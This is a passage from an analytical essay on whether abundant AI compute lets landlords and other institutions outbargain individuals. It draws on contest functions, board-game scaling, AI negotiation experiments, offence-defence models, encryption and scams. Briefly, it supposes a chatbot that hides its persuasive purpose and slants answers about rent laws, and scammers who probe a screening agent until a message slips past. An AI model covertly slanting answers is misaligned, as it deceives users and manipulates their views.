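Economists call this formula a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study competition for political favours. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys its uses in lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races and war. As the exponent approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort doesn't affect the odds. As it approaches infinity, whoever makes even slightly more effort always wins.

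Game researchers use the same formula, which they call the Bradley-Terry model. Each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength is proportional to compute raised to the power b, this is exactly the contest function.

An exponent of 1 results when each side makes as many independent attempts as its compute allows and the best attempt wins, as in the earlier example of a thousand attempts against one. If the attempts overlap, so that a hundred times the compute produces only ten times as many different ideas, the exponent falls to 0.5.

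The formula takes the compute ratio as given, but in practice each side decides how much to spend on compute. Suppose the landlord and the tenant are fighting over $600 of rent and both care only about the money. With an exponent of 1, each does best by spending $150 if the other does the same. Together they spend $300, half the prize, and the odds are still even, as in San Gimignano. With an exponent of 0.1, each would spend only $15. The spending becomes unequal if the tenant can't afford $150, or if the landlord has more at stake. If a precedent makes winning worth 100 times as much to the landlord as to the tenant, the landlord will spend 100 times as much. The landlord then wins 99 percent of the time with an exponent of 1, and 61 percent with an exponent of 0.1.

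### When one side has the better case

The basic formula assumes the two sides differ only in compute. To account for the merits of a lawsuit, economists multiply one side's strength by a weight. Suppose the tenant is plainly in the right and gets a weight of 10, while the landlord has a thousand times the tenant's compute. With an exponent of 1, the landlord still wins 99 percent of the time. With an exponent of 0.1, the landlord wins only 17 percent of the time and would need ten billion times the tenant's compute for even odds. When the exponent is low, a fairly modest legal advantage can outweigh an enormous advantage in compute.

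Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, studies head starts, which are advantages a side has even if it makes no effort. For example, a court might protect a tenant who never answers the landlord's letter. A head start matters less as both sides spend more. Suppose the exponent is 1, the tenant has a head start worth $9 of compute and spends $1, and the landlord spends $10. The odds are even. If both spend a hundred times as much, the tenant has the equivalent of $109 against the landlord's $1,000, and the tenant's chance falls from 50 percent to about 10, even though the landlord still spends ten times as much as the tenant. Cheaper AI could therefore weaken some legal protections even if the tenant's budget grew as fast as the landlord's.

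### What board games measured

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how compute affects winning in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved copies of the networks at different stages of training and had each pair of copies play 1,024 games.

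Jones measured their strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. Jones summarized this by saying that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The 500-point slope implies a slightly higher exponent, about 1.25. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a later study of the same kind of player, notes that the slope stayed constant across board sizes.

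In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found a lower exponent, 0.55, for both Connect Four and the board game Pentago. They calculated about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data and weren't certain why it was so much higher. A player with ten times its opponent's training compute would win about 95 percent of games if the exponent were 1.3 and 78 percent if it were 0.55.

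These exponents describe training compute, which matters most when one side has a better model. The landlord and the tenant may rent the same model, so inference compute matters more for them. Jones varied how many possible moves trained players searched before each turn, and found that ten times the training could replace about 15 times the search. If 15 times the search is worth the same 500 points, ten times the search is worth about 425, which implies an exponent of roughly 1.1. This holds only over a limited range, because each player's gains from searching eventually levelled off.

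Board games probably overstate the exponents in everyday disputes, because neither player starts with a better position or case and the one who finds better moves always wins. A landlord's agent, however skilled, can't get around a clause that says the rent may not rise by more than 3 percent. Elo ratings also treat strength as a single number, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every move has a counter. Jones checked for this by having the Hex players face one top-rated opponent, and found a similar pattern.

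### Perfect play and draws

In a game that can be played perfectly, extra compute stops helping once a player has learned to do so. The best of Jones's Hex players matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training one to that level on the largest board took just under three hours on a single gaming graphics card. An institution with a million cards would gain no advantage over such a player. When both sides play Hex perfectly, whoever moves first wins, so each side wins half the games if they take turns going first.

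Neumann and Gros saw the same thing in Connect Four. Strength rose steadily with compute until the players were within about ten Elo points of a perfect player, a gap that gives the perfect player a 51 percent win rate, and then stopped rising. A weaker side therefore doesn't need to match its opponent's compute budget, but it does need enough compute to get close to perfect play.

How much that takes depends on how complicated the game is. Jones found that the compute needed for perfect Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued beyond the boards Jones tested, the same gaming card would take about six days for an 11×11 board and nearly 100,000 years for a 19×19 board. A million cards could do the larger board in about five weeks. Against an opponent with a million cards, a person with one would therefore have an equal chance on the 11×11 board but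 almost none on the 19×19 board, even though the rules are the same.

Extra compute can stop helping sooner when draws are possible, because a player who can always avoid losing doesn't need to find the best moves. A modest chess engine that reliably held a draw would never lose to a much larger one. In a rent dispute, the value of a draw depends on what happens without an agreement. A stalemate suits the tenant if the old rent continues until the two sides agree, but it suits the landlord if the lease ends.

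Simple disputes probably resemble small boards, since there are only so many good arguments about a late fee and an agent with little compute can find them all. A fight over a new rent law is closer to a very large board, with many people to persuade and no known best strategy. No one has Elo ratings for either kind of dispute, but the exponent can be estimated from a compute ratio r and a win rate p as b = log(p/(1 − p))/log r. If landlords with a thousand times the compute won 60 percent of otherwise even disputes, the exponent would be about 0.06, and if they won 97 percent, it would be about 0.5.

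## Bargaining between unequal agents

In a negotiation, unlike a board game, both sides can gain, because a buyer will often pay more than the lowest price the seller would accept. Economists call the difference the surplus. If a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $50, any price in between splits a $30 surplus between them. A better agent could help its principal by finding deals that a worse one would miss, or by getting a larger share of the surplus. The third premise is about the share, which several experiments have measured.

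### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) probably describes the trial Krier had in mind. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software, and nobody could step in until trading ended.

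Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people met afterwards and swapped the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of the average price. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus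 sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These estimates may be a little high, because agents chose their trading partners and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Those 28 people could see both sets of results, but a tenant whose agent agrees to pay $40 a month too much will never see what a better agent would have got.

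Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and although aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

The participants were volunteers trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and at least one asked for an agent that wouldn't come across as a haggler. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. A landlord with millions of dollars in rent at stake would have far more reason to tune its agents than these volunteers did.

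### Weak buyers and weak sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that stronger models got better deals. They had nine models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations between two strong agents, buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weak agent took in 7 to 14 percent less. The strong model was DeepSeek-R1 and the weak ones included GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect the homes.

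The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points.

The retail price may explain part of this. Two strong agents settled about 6 percent below it on average, so a buyer who couldn't haggle and paid the full price would lose only about that much. A weak seller could be pushed much further, down to the wholesale cost. If that's right, an advertised rent gives some protection even to tenants with poor agents.

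The weakest agents also made mistakes. One small model exceeded its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases. Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A user can easily prevent both mistakes by setting a hard limit on payments and telling the agent a budget below the true one. Buyers with small budgets also bargained harder, and the gap in average discounts between the lowest and highest budgets was nearly 9 percentage points.

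### Creating value and dividing it

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments that separate the size of the surplus from its division. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the basic version, a seller whose product costs $30 a unit to make negotiates with a buyer who can resell it for $60. They take turns offering a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

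More capable models created more value. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the providers' best models achieved 98.9 percent of the largest possible surplus on average, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest group. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which the best models never did. The difference in surplus supports part of Krier's argument, since a person who got half of the smaller surplus would do equally well with 46 percent of the larger one.

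When both models came from the same provider, the stronger one also took a larger share of the surplus. The buyer got 52.3 percent when GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 35.2 percent when GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2. As in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, using a weaker agent hurt sellers more than buyers. Against GPT-5.2, switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini reduced a buyer's share by about 3 percentage points and a seller's by about 14.

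Across providers, a model's capability poorly predicted its share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were almost equally good at creating value, at 98.2 and 98.7 percent. But when the three providers' best models faced one another, GPT-5.2 kept 43.3 percent of the surplus as a seller and Qwen3-Max only 27.3 percent. Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 47.9 percent as a seller and 66.7 percent as a buyer. Gemini tended to open by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, while Qwen, as a seller, passively added a margin to its costs.

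A person could therefore gain more by choosing a model that bargains well than by paying for a more capable one. Liang and Xu advise firms to simulate a particular pairing of agents before relying on it. A landlord can easily afford thousands of simulations against the few models that most tenants use. A tenant would probably need a consumer organisation to run the tests and publish the results.

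Patience had the biggest influence on the split. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with each round of delay. Buyers got 40.2 percent of the surplus when delay hurt them much more than the seller, and 70.9 percent when it hurt the seller much more. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the main experiment could explain, although that was only about 15 percent of the total variation. A tenant who has to sign by Friday is in a weak position even with an excellent agent. Still, game theory predicts much more extreme splits, with the buyer getting 13 percent when impatient and 91 percent when patient. All nine models settled closer to an even division, which helps the weaker side.

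Liang and Xu also tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The average negotiation fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the division of the surplus didn't change significantly. But both sides used the same effort each time, so their compute ratio stayed at about one. At that ratio, the contest function gives even odds whatever the exponent. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if only the landlord's agent used more reasoning effort.

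### Spending compute on the other side's next move

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate with each other repeatedly and gave one of them much more compute. In one game, a buyer with a budget of $63 faces a seller with a cost of $43, so there is $20 to divide.

Before each message, the agent with extra compute generates several strategies and drafts a message for each. A second model, given the record of past negotiations, imitates the opponent. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation against this model for each draft, then sends the draft that led to the best result. The table shows the agent's token use as a multiple of an ordinary agent's, and the increase in average reward, in points on the paper's scale.

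| Model | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 times the tokens, +4.3 | 11 times, +12.1 | 29 times, +12.7 |
| Claude | 5 times, +3.1 | 13 times, +4.7 | 26 times, +6.5 |
| Qwen | 5 times, +3.6 | 9 times, +10.7 | 23 times, +10.1 |
| Llama | 4 times, +1.9 | 6 times, +8.8 | 13 times, +14.6 |

For Gemini and Qwen, nearly all the benefit came from the first tenfold increase or so. Llama was still improving at the end, but the margins of error are often 5 points or more either way.

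If Gemini's 12 points are 12 percent of the money at stake, and the split was even before, an elevenfold compute ratio turns 50–50 into 62–38. If shares follow the same formula as odds, the contest exponent is about 0.2, and a thousandfold ratio would give the stronger side 80 percent. That is probably too high, since Gemini's gains had levelled off well before a thousandfold ratio.

How the agent used the compute also mattered. Letting Qwen think longer raised its reward by 11.2 points as a seller but lowered it by 0.4 as a buyer, a change well within the margin of error. With opponent simulation, its reward rose by 18.5 points as a seller and 10.0 as a buyer. Liu and colleagues also proved that no single strategy in their games is best against every opponent, which is one reason studying a particular opponent helps.

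The imitation became more accurate as the record of past negotiations grew. This favours the landlord, unless the tenants' agents pool their records. If many tenants use the same model, what the landlord learns from one tenant's agent may help it predict the others.

### The people giving the instructions

Two people using the same model can get very different deals. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned larger bonuses for better results.

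When AI agents negotiated for people, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. According to Bronevetsky (2026), who organised a talk by Imas on the study, differences between the people writing the instructions accounted for 73 percent of the variation. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17 percent. Changing the AI model made little difference. Imas and his co-authors call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

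Both findings are hard to reconcile with *Project Deal*, where the model mattered and instructions to bargain hard didn't. The kind of instructions may explain the difference. Imas's participants wrote whole strategies and tested them, while Anthropic only checked whether people had asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Anthropic also based each agent's instructions on an interview, which may have evened out differences in people's skill at writing them. If so, a good interview could help people who write poor instructions.

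*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger competition in which instructions also mattered. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held 182,812 negotiations, and a warm tone affected the outcomes. A tenant's agent can be as friendly as a landlord's without using more compute. But tone can't fully explain unequal deals, because the differences between providers persisted when Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers.

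### The missing experiment

Most of these experiments compared different models or different instructions. Liu and colleagues varied one side's inference compute, but mostly to no more than about 30 times the opponent's. None of the experiments gave one side more instances than the other.

A simple test would have the agents of 100 tenants negotiate rent with one landlord. In the first round, the landlord would use 100 agents that couldn't communicate with each other. In the second, those agents would share a record of every offer and reply. If every agent used the same model and the same number of tokens, any rise in the average rent would come from the shared record. A third round could let the tenants' agents share information too, to test whether they can match the landlord's coordination.

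### Why a rival offer can beat a better agent

An outside option is what someone gets if a negotiation fails. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,700 a month to stay in a flat, and the landlord would accept $1,400 before looking for someone else. If the landlord's agent wins a share s of the difference, the rent is

1,400 + s × (1,700 − 1,400)

With equal agents, s is 0.5 and the rent is $1,550. If the landlord's agent is much better and s is 0.8, the rent is $1,640. Getting an equally good agent would save the tenant $90 a month.

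Suppose the tenant keeps the weak agent but finds a similar flat that would cost $1,500 a month, including the expense of moving. The tenant will now pay no more than $1,500 to stay, even if the landlord's agent could take the entire surplus. The rent therefore falls to 1,400 + 0.8 × 100, or $1,480. The rival offer saves $160, much more than the better agent would. In some bargaining models, the offer only sets a ceiling, so the rent would be $1,500 and the saving $140.

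The rival offer is worth more to a tenant with a weak agent than to one with a strong agent. Each dollar off the alternative lowers the rent by s dollars, which is 80 cents with the weak agent but only 50 cents between equal agents. The offer also makes the quality of the agent less important, because upgrading to an equal agent then saves only another $30.

Competition between sellers can help even more. If a second landlord would let an identical flat for $1,420, the first has to come close to that price or lose the tenant. The tenant's agent only has to tell each landlord the other's offer and pick the lower one, which takes absolute capability but no skill at haggling. *The Coasean Singularity?* expects agents to make searching and dealing much easier, so finding these offers may be the most valuable thing a personal agent does in a negotiation.

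Liang and Xu left this protection out by setting both sides' outside options to zero, so that bargaining strength could have its full effect. In *Project Deal*, competition sometimes helped the seller. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

When housing is scarce, landlords have more alternatives than tenants, and faster searching doesn't change that. Moving can also be so difficult, for instance for a family with children at a local school, that a cheaper flat elsewhere is hardly an alternative. Rival landlords who use pricing software may not undercut each other.

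Companies may also stop agents from looking for alternatives. Pattison and colleagues point to Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, in which a preliminary injunction suggests that an agent may need permission from the platform as well as from its user. A shop that can refuse permission can make its prices harder to compare. And many dealings with institutions involve no rival, since nobody can take a tax bill or a benefit claim to a competing government office.

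## Whether defending a person costs less than attacking one

A rival offer protects a tenant from a stronger agent and takes very little compute. According to the fourth premise, such defenses are rare, and a person usually needs nearly as much compute as an opponent to be safe from it.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender has to spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If $1 of the tenant's compute cancels out $1,000 of the landlord's, the landlord needs more than a thousand times the tenant's compute to gain anything. (Security scholars also use the term for how much damage attacks do or how tempting they are, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out.)

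Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides spend more. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border protects much more than twice as well. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and the German invasion of 1940 took advantage of the gap.

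Their model of software security works in a similar way. A program contains N flaws that nobody has found yet. One unit of effort finds one flaw, for either side, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker can expect to find this many flaws that still work:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

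| Defender's effort | Working flaws found with equal effort | Working flaws found with 1,000 times the effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | No effort is enough |

When both sides increase their effort together, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If the defender uses 50 units, an attacker can still expect to find a working flaw with only 2. If the defender uses 100 units, even a thousandfold advantage in compute doesn't help the attacker.

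Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. In their example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one army unit, and defenders can hold off twice their own number. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads its unit evenly across the crossings, and the attacker sends all of its unit to one of them, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through, but if each has five, none do.

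In both models, the number of openings is finite, and only so much effort is useful at each one. The defender wins at any opening that both sides have fully covered. Attackers do well until defenders fill their gaps, and then do badly. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defence against drone swarms might meet these conditions and that missile defence probably wouldn't.

Better AI tools amount to more effort on both sides, so they could help attackers for years before they help defenders. In software, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Two sides using similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If a program has 100 flaws, and the defender finds and fixes 50 while the attacker finds 60, the attacker can expect to have 30 working flaws when the discoveries are unrelated, but only 10 when both sides find flaws in exactly the same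 order. This overlap doesn't help against an attacker with enough compute to find all 100, who gets 50 either way.

A lease is closer to the bottom row of the table because it has a fixed number of clauses, and the tenant's agent can check all of them for a few cents.

### Encryption, the best case for the weaker side

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of random bits. If the cipher is well designed, an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If the attacker has a million times more compute, the user can cancel that advantage by making the key 20 bits longer, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

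A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together do about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second. Testing a key takes far more than one operation, but even if it took only one, those chips would need about 270 million years to try every key. Anyone who wants more protection can use a 256-bit key. With AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that means 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, which a phone does without noticeable delay.

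Websites also need public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) uses the older system RSA as its example. The user multiplies two large secret prime numbers, which is easy, and publishes the product. An attacker who recovers the primes can work out the private key, but recovering them is believed to take a very large amount of computation if the numbers are large enough.

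That belief is less certain than the arithmetic of trying every key. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor a number than trying every divisor, so an extra bit increases the work by much less than a factor of two, and a new idea could reduce the work further. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude in September 2026 to adapt factoring software for graphics chips. Factoring one 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 years of chip time. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost roughly half a million dollars, which a company could afford but most people could not.

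In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed to attack 1024-bit RSA keys. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, the agents' program forged a digital signature in a simulation with 3.5 times less computing time than an earlier academic method, and with under a thousandth of the computation needed to break the key itself. DeepMind also estimated a 1,600-fold improvement for a harder kind of forgery, based on calculation rather than measurement.

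The other finding applies to attackers who want to break many keys. They can do one large preparatory calculation and reuse it, and the new method makes each additional key about 30 times cheaper to break. A landlord who prepares once for 20,000 flats has the same kind of advantage. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Modern systems nearly always use these longer keys, so the people mainly at risk are those who depend on old equipment that nobody has updated.

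The following month, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't publish the methods. The NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies said the discoveries didn't pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics already exist as a replacement, and NIST (2026), which sets them, said it remained confident in them.

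For a short time, a few companies and a government knew about weaknesses that the public didn't. No amount of compute would let a tenant make up for that, because the tenant can't choose which encryption a bank uses. The tenant can only install updates and wait for the bank to do the same. Changing the cipher also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and may be able to read years later.

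Attackers can also bypass encryption by deceiving people. Most data breaches result from human error, according to IBM figures cited in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. For example, a 256-bit key doesn't protect someone who reads a login code to a caller pretending to be the bank.

### One fix for every user

People don't have to find the flaws in their own phones. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a program as a single defender, because one fix protects all its users. A $1 million fix for a billion phones costs a tenth of a cent per phone. The attacker's compute should therefore be compared with the phone maker's, which may well be greater.

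Sharing information about flaws can also help defenders. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Flaws are hard to keep secret, and people who learn of them can fix them. Armies, by contrast, rarely publish the locations of their minefields, because outsiders can offer little useful advice on where to place the mines.

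The attacker's main advantage is that defenders have to secure a vast number of openings while attackers need to succeed only once, as CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out. A company that closes each of 100 openings with 99 percent reliability has only a 37 percent chance of closing all of them.

Many people also install fixes late. Suppose a billion people use a program, and each week half of those still running the old version update it. After four weeks, 62.5 million are still unprotected. They may be in more danger than before the fix came out, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs.

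Even well-equipped organisations can be slow to fix their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to replace the cryptography in their own systems. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which could still be almost seven months after their announcement. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. Breaking ciphers is a different skill, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that attackers using open models could catch up before slower organisations have finished. People whose fixes arrive after that would benefit little from the head start that restricted models give defenders.

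*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that higher spending may eventually favour defence, but that organisations with outdated security will benefit only if they spend the money. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who makes no effort leaves every flaw open to the attacker. A tenant's bank details may be on a landlord's old server, where the tenant's AI agent can do nothing to protect them.

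### Slowing the attacker down

A computer could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs almost instantly. But if a bank locks the account after five wrong guesses, an attacker who knows nothing about a randomly chosen PIN has a 0.05 percent chance of getting in, regardless of compute. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) lists account lock-outs, transfer limits and human approval for risky actions among the ways defenders can slow an attack.

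The lock-out protects each account better than it protects the bank's customers as a group. An attacker who tries five PINs on each of a million accounts can expect to get into 500 of them. Someone with millions of instances therefore gains by attacking many people at once, even if the chance of success against each person doesn't change.

Surprisingly few layers of defence can offset that advantage. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent checks, and each one lets through 10 percent of attempts. One attempt in 100,000 then succeeds, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance. If the attacker makes a million attempts, success is almost certain, but three more checks bring the chance back down to 1 percent. Adding checks is similar to adding bits to an encryption key, but it works only if the checks fail for different reasons. If the same model runs all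 eight and has one blind spot, an attacker who finds it can get past all of them.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to defend against in this way because there is no finite list of arguments and appeals. An institution with enough compute could also hold persuasive conversations with millions of people at once and adapt each one to the listener.

People who know that a conversation is meant to persuade them can easily protect themselves by refusing to have it. Suppose an openly persuasive chatbot would move the people who talk to it by 20 percentage points on average. If only one person in 20 agrees to talk, average opinion among everyone invited would shift by 1 point.

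A chatbot that hid its purpose would take that protection away. For example, people might use it as an everyday assistant while it slanted its answers about rent laws. Not all persuasion is harmful, though, since good arguments change some people's minds.

To test the fourth premise on persuasion, researchers would have to vary how much compute the persuader used and give some listeners their own agents. A listener's agent might do very well if it only had to point out a false statistic. It would have a harder job if the persuader made only true claims but left out the facts on the other side, because it would have to find what was missing.

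Fogelson and colleagues say the choice of measure matters for some abilities, including persuasiveness. If persuasiveness has no upper limit in the terms people care about, they expect a few wealthy actors to be the most persuasive. The share of listeners who change their minds does have a limit, so by that measure actors with small budgets should eventually catch up. Even then, a person with an equally persuasive agent wouldn't necessarily be harder to persuade.

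### Scams

An agent could screen its user's messages for scams, but this is difficult, mainly because most messages are honest. Suppose 5 out of every 1,000 messages are scams, and the agent catches 95 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It will catch about 5 scams and raise about 20 false alarms. At ten minutes per warning, the user would need about four hours to check them all, and many people would start ignoring the warnings.

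Better models should reduce both kinds of error, but scammers can use them too. A scammer may also be able to test messages on a copy of the same screening agent, with no lock-out after five failures. If each version of a message has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, 60 versions give a 95 percent chance that at least one does. The scammer can then send that version to everyone who uses the agent. In response, the provider could use one victim's report to block the message for all other users.

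A firm rule about payments may protect people better than a clever agent. For example, a user could forbid the agent to pay a new recipient more than $200 without first waiting a day and calling a number the user already had. The rule works even if the scammer has a much better model, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the message. It fails if the user overrides it, and a persuasive scammer will try to get the user to do that. It also delays legitimate payments, so a tenant could lose a real flat if the deposit is due that evening.

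### Which disputes favour the defender

The fourth premise is wrong for well-designed encryption and often wrong for up-to-date software, where someone else pays for the individual's defence. It is more plausible for scams and persuasion. In most disputes with a landlord, some parts take little work to defend and others take more.

Suppose a landlord's agent sends each tenant a bill with 40 service charges. The tenant's agent can compare each charge with the lease for a cent, so it will catch a charge that the lease doesn't allow, however much compute went into wording it. It is much harder to check whether a plumber spent three hours on the boiler. If checking takes $30 worth of somebody's time and the charge is $15, the tenant is better off paying. The landlord's agent could learn to keep doubtful charges just below the cost of checking them.

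If 100 tenants received the same $15 charge, they could share one $30 investigation for 30 cents each. A law requiring landlords to attach receipts and time sheets could also make checking cheap for everyone. Neither solution requires the tenants to have nearly as much compute as the landlord, though checking would become expensive again if the landlord forged receipts.

How safely a person can refuse also varies. A tenant can ignore an advertisement for the landlord's new insurance policy without consequence, but refusing to pay a service charge may put the tenancy at risk. A person can't ignore a tax demand either. When refusing is this risky, the defender has to answer each new claim on its merits, and an institution can produce claims with very little effort.

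When defending is easier than attacking, the weaker party doesn't always benefit, because individuals sometimes have to attack. A tenant who wants a refund or a repair has to overcome the landlord's defence. If the landlord's agent can answer every complaint for a cent by requesting more documents, and the tenant needs an hour to find each one, the landlord spends less on the dispute than the tenant does.

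Attacking sometimes takes fewer resources than defending, no matter who has more compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents developed with the help of a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A government with a million times an attacker's compute might still be unable to protect its citizens from a biological attack.

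## How compute turns into power, and what stands in its way

The fifth premise is that institutions can turn many small wins, such as an extra $20 a month from every tenant, into power that votes, law and competition no longer check. Power here means the ability to get an outcome that other people resist. A company exercises power when it gets a motorway built through a village that objects, but not when it sells people kettles they want.

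### Counting heads and weighing resources

Some ways of settling disagreements give each person equal weight. Each voter has one ballot and each juror one vote, and a landlord running a million AI instances can't add a juror. Other systems give more weight to those with more resources. In a market, a person with $1,000 to spend has ten times the say of a person with $100. In lobbying, litigation and war, the side that can pay for more has better odds.

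Compute counts directly only in systems that weigh resources, but these overlap with systems that count votes. A landlord that expects to lose a vote on rent control can ask a court to strike the law down, or threaten to stop building. Even if the law survives, it helps a tenant only if clerks, judges and perhaps a bailiff enforce it.

### Replacing people who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two reasons why governments and economies mostly serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and governments and companies need people's work. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has good reason to educate them and to avoid angering too many of them. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections and is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

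Officials can also refuse orders. Suppose a governor gives an illegal order that takes 1,000 officials to carry out, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is about 0.004 percent. If software replaces 900 of them, the chance rises to 37 percent, and if it replaces 990, to 90 percent. (Real officials influence one another, and the governor can fire the first few who object, so the true change would be less dramatic.)

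The instances that replace the officials might refuse too. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so one decision about how to train the model replaces 990 officials' individual decisions about whether to obey. The model could be a stronger check than the officials were if it is trained to refuse illegal orders, but it would be no check if it is trained to obey the governor.

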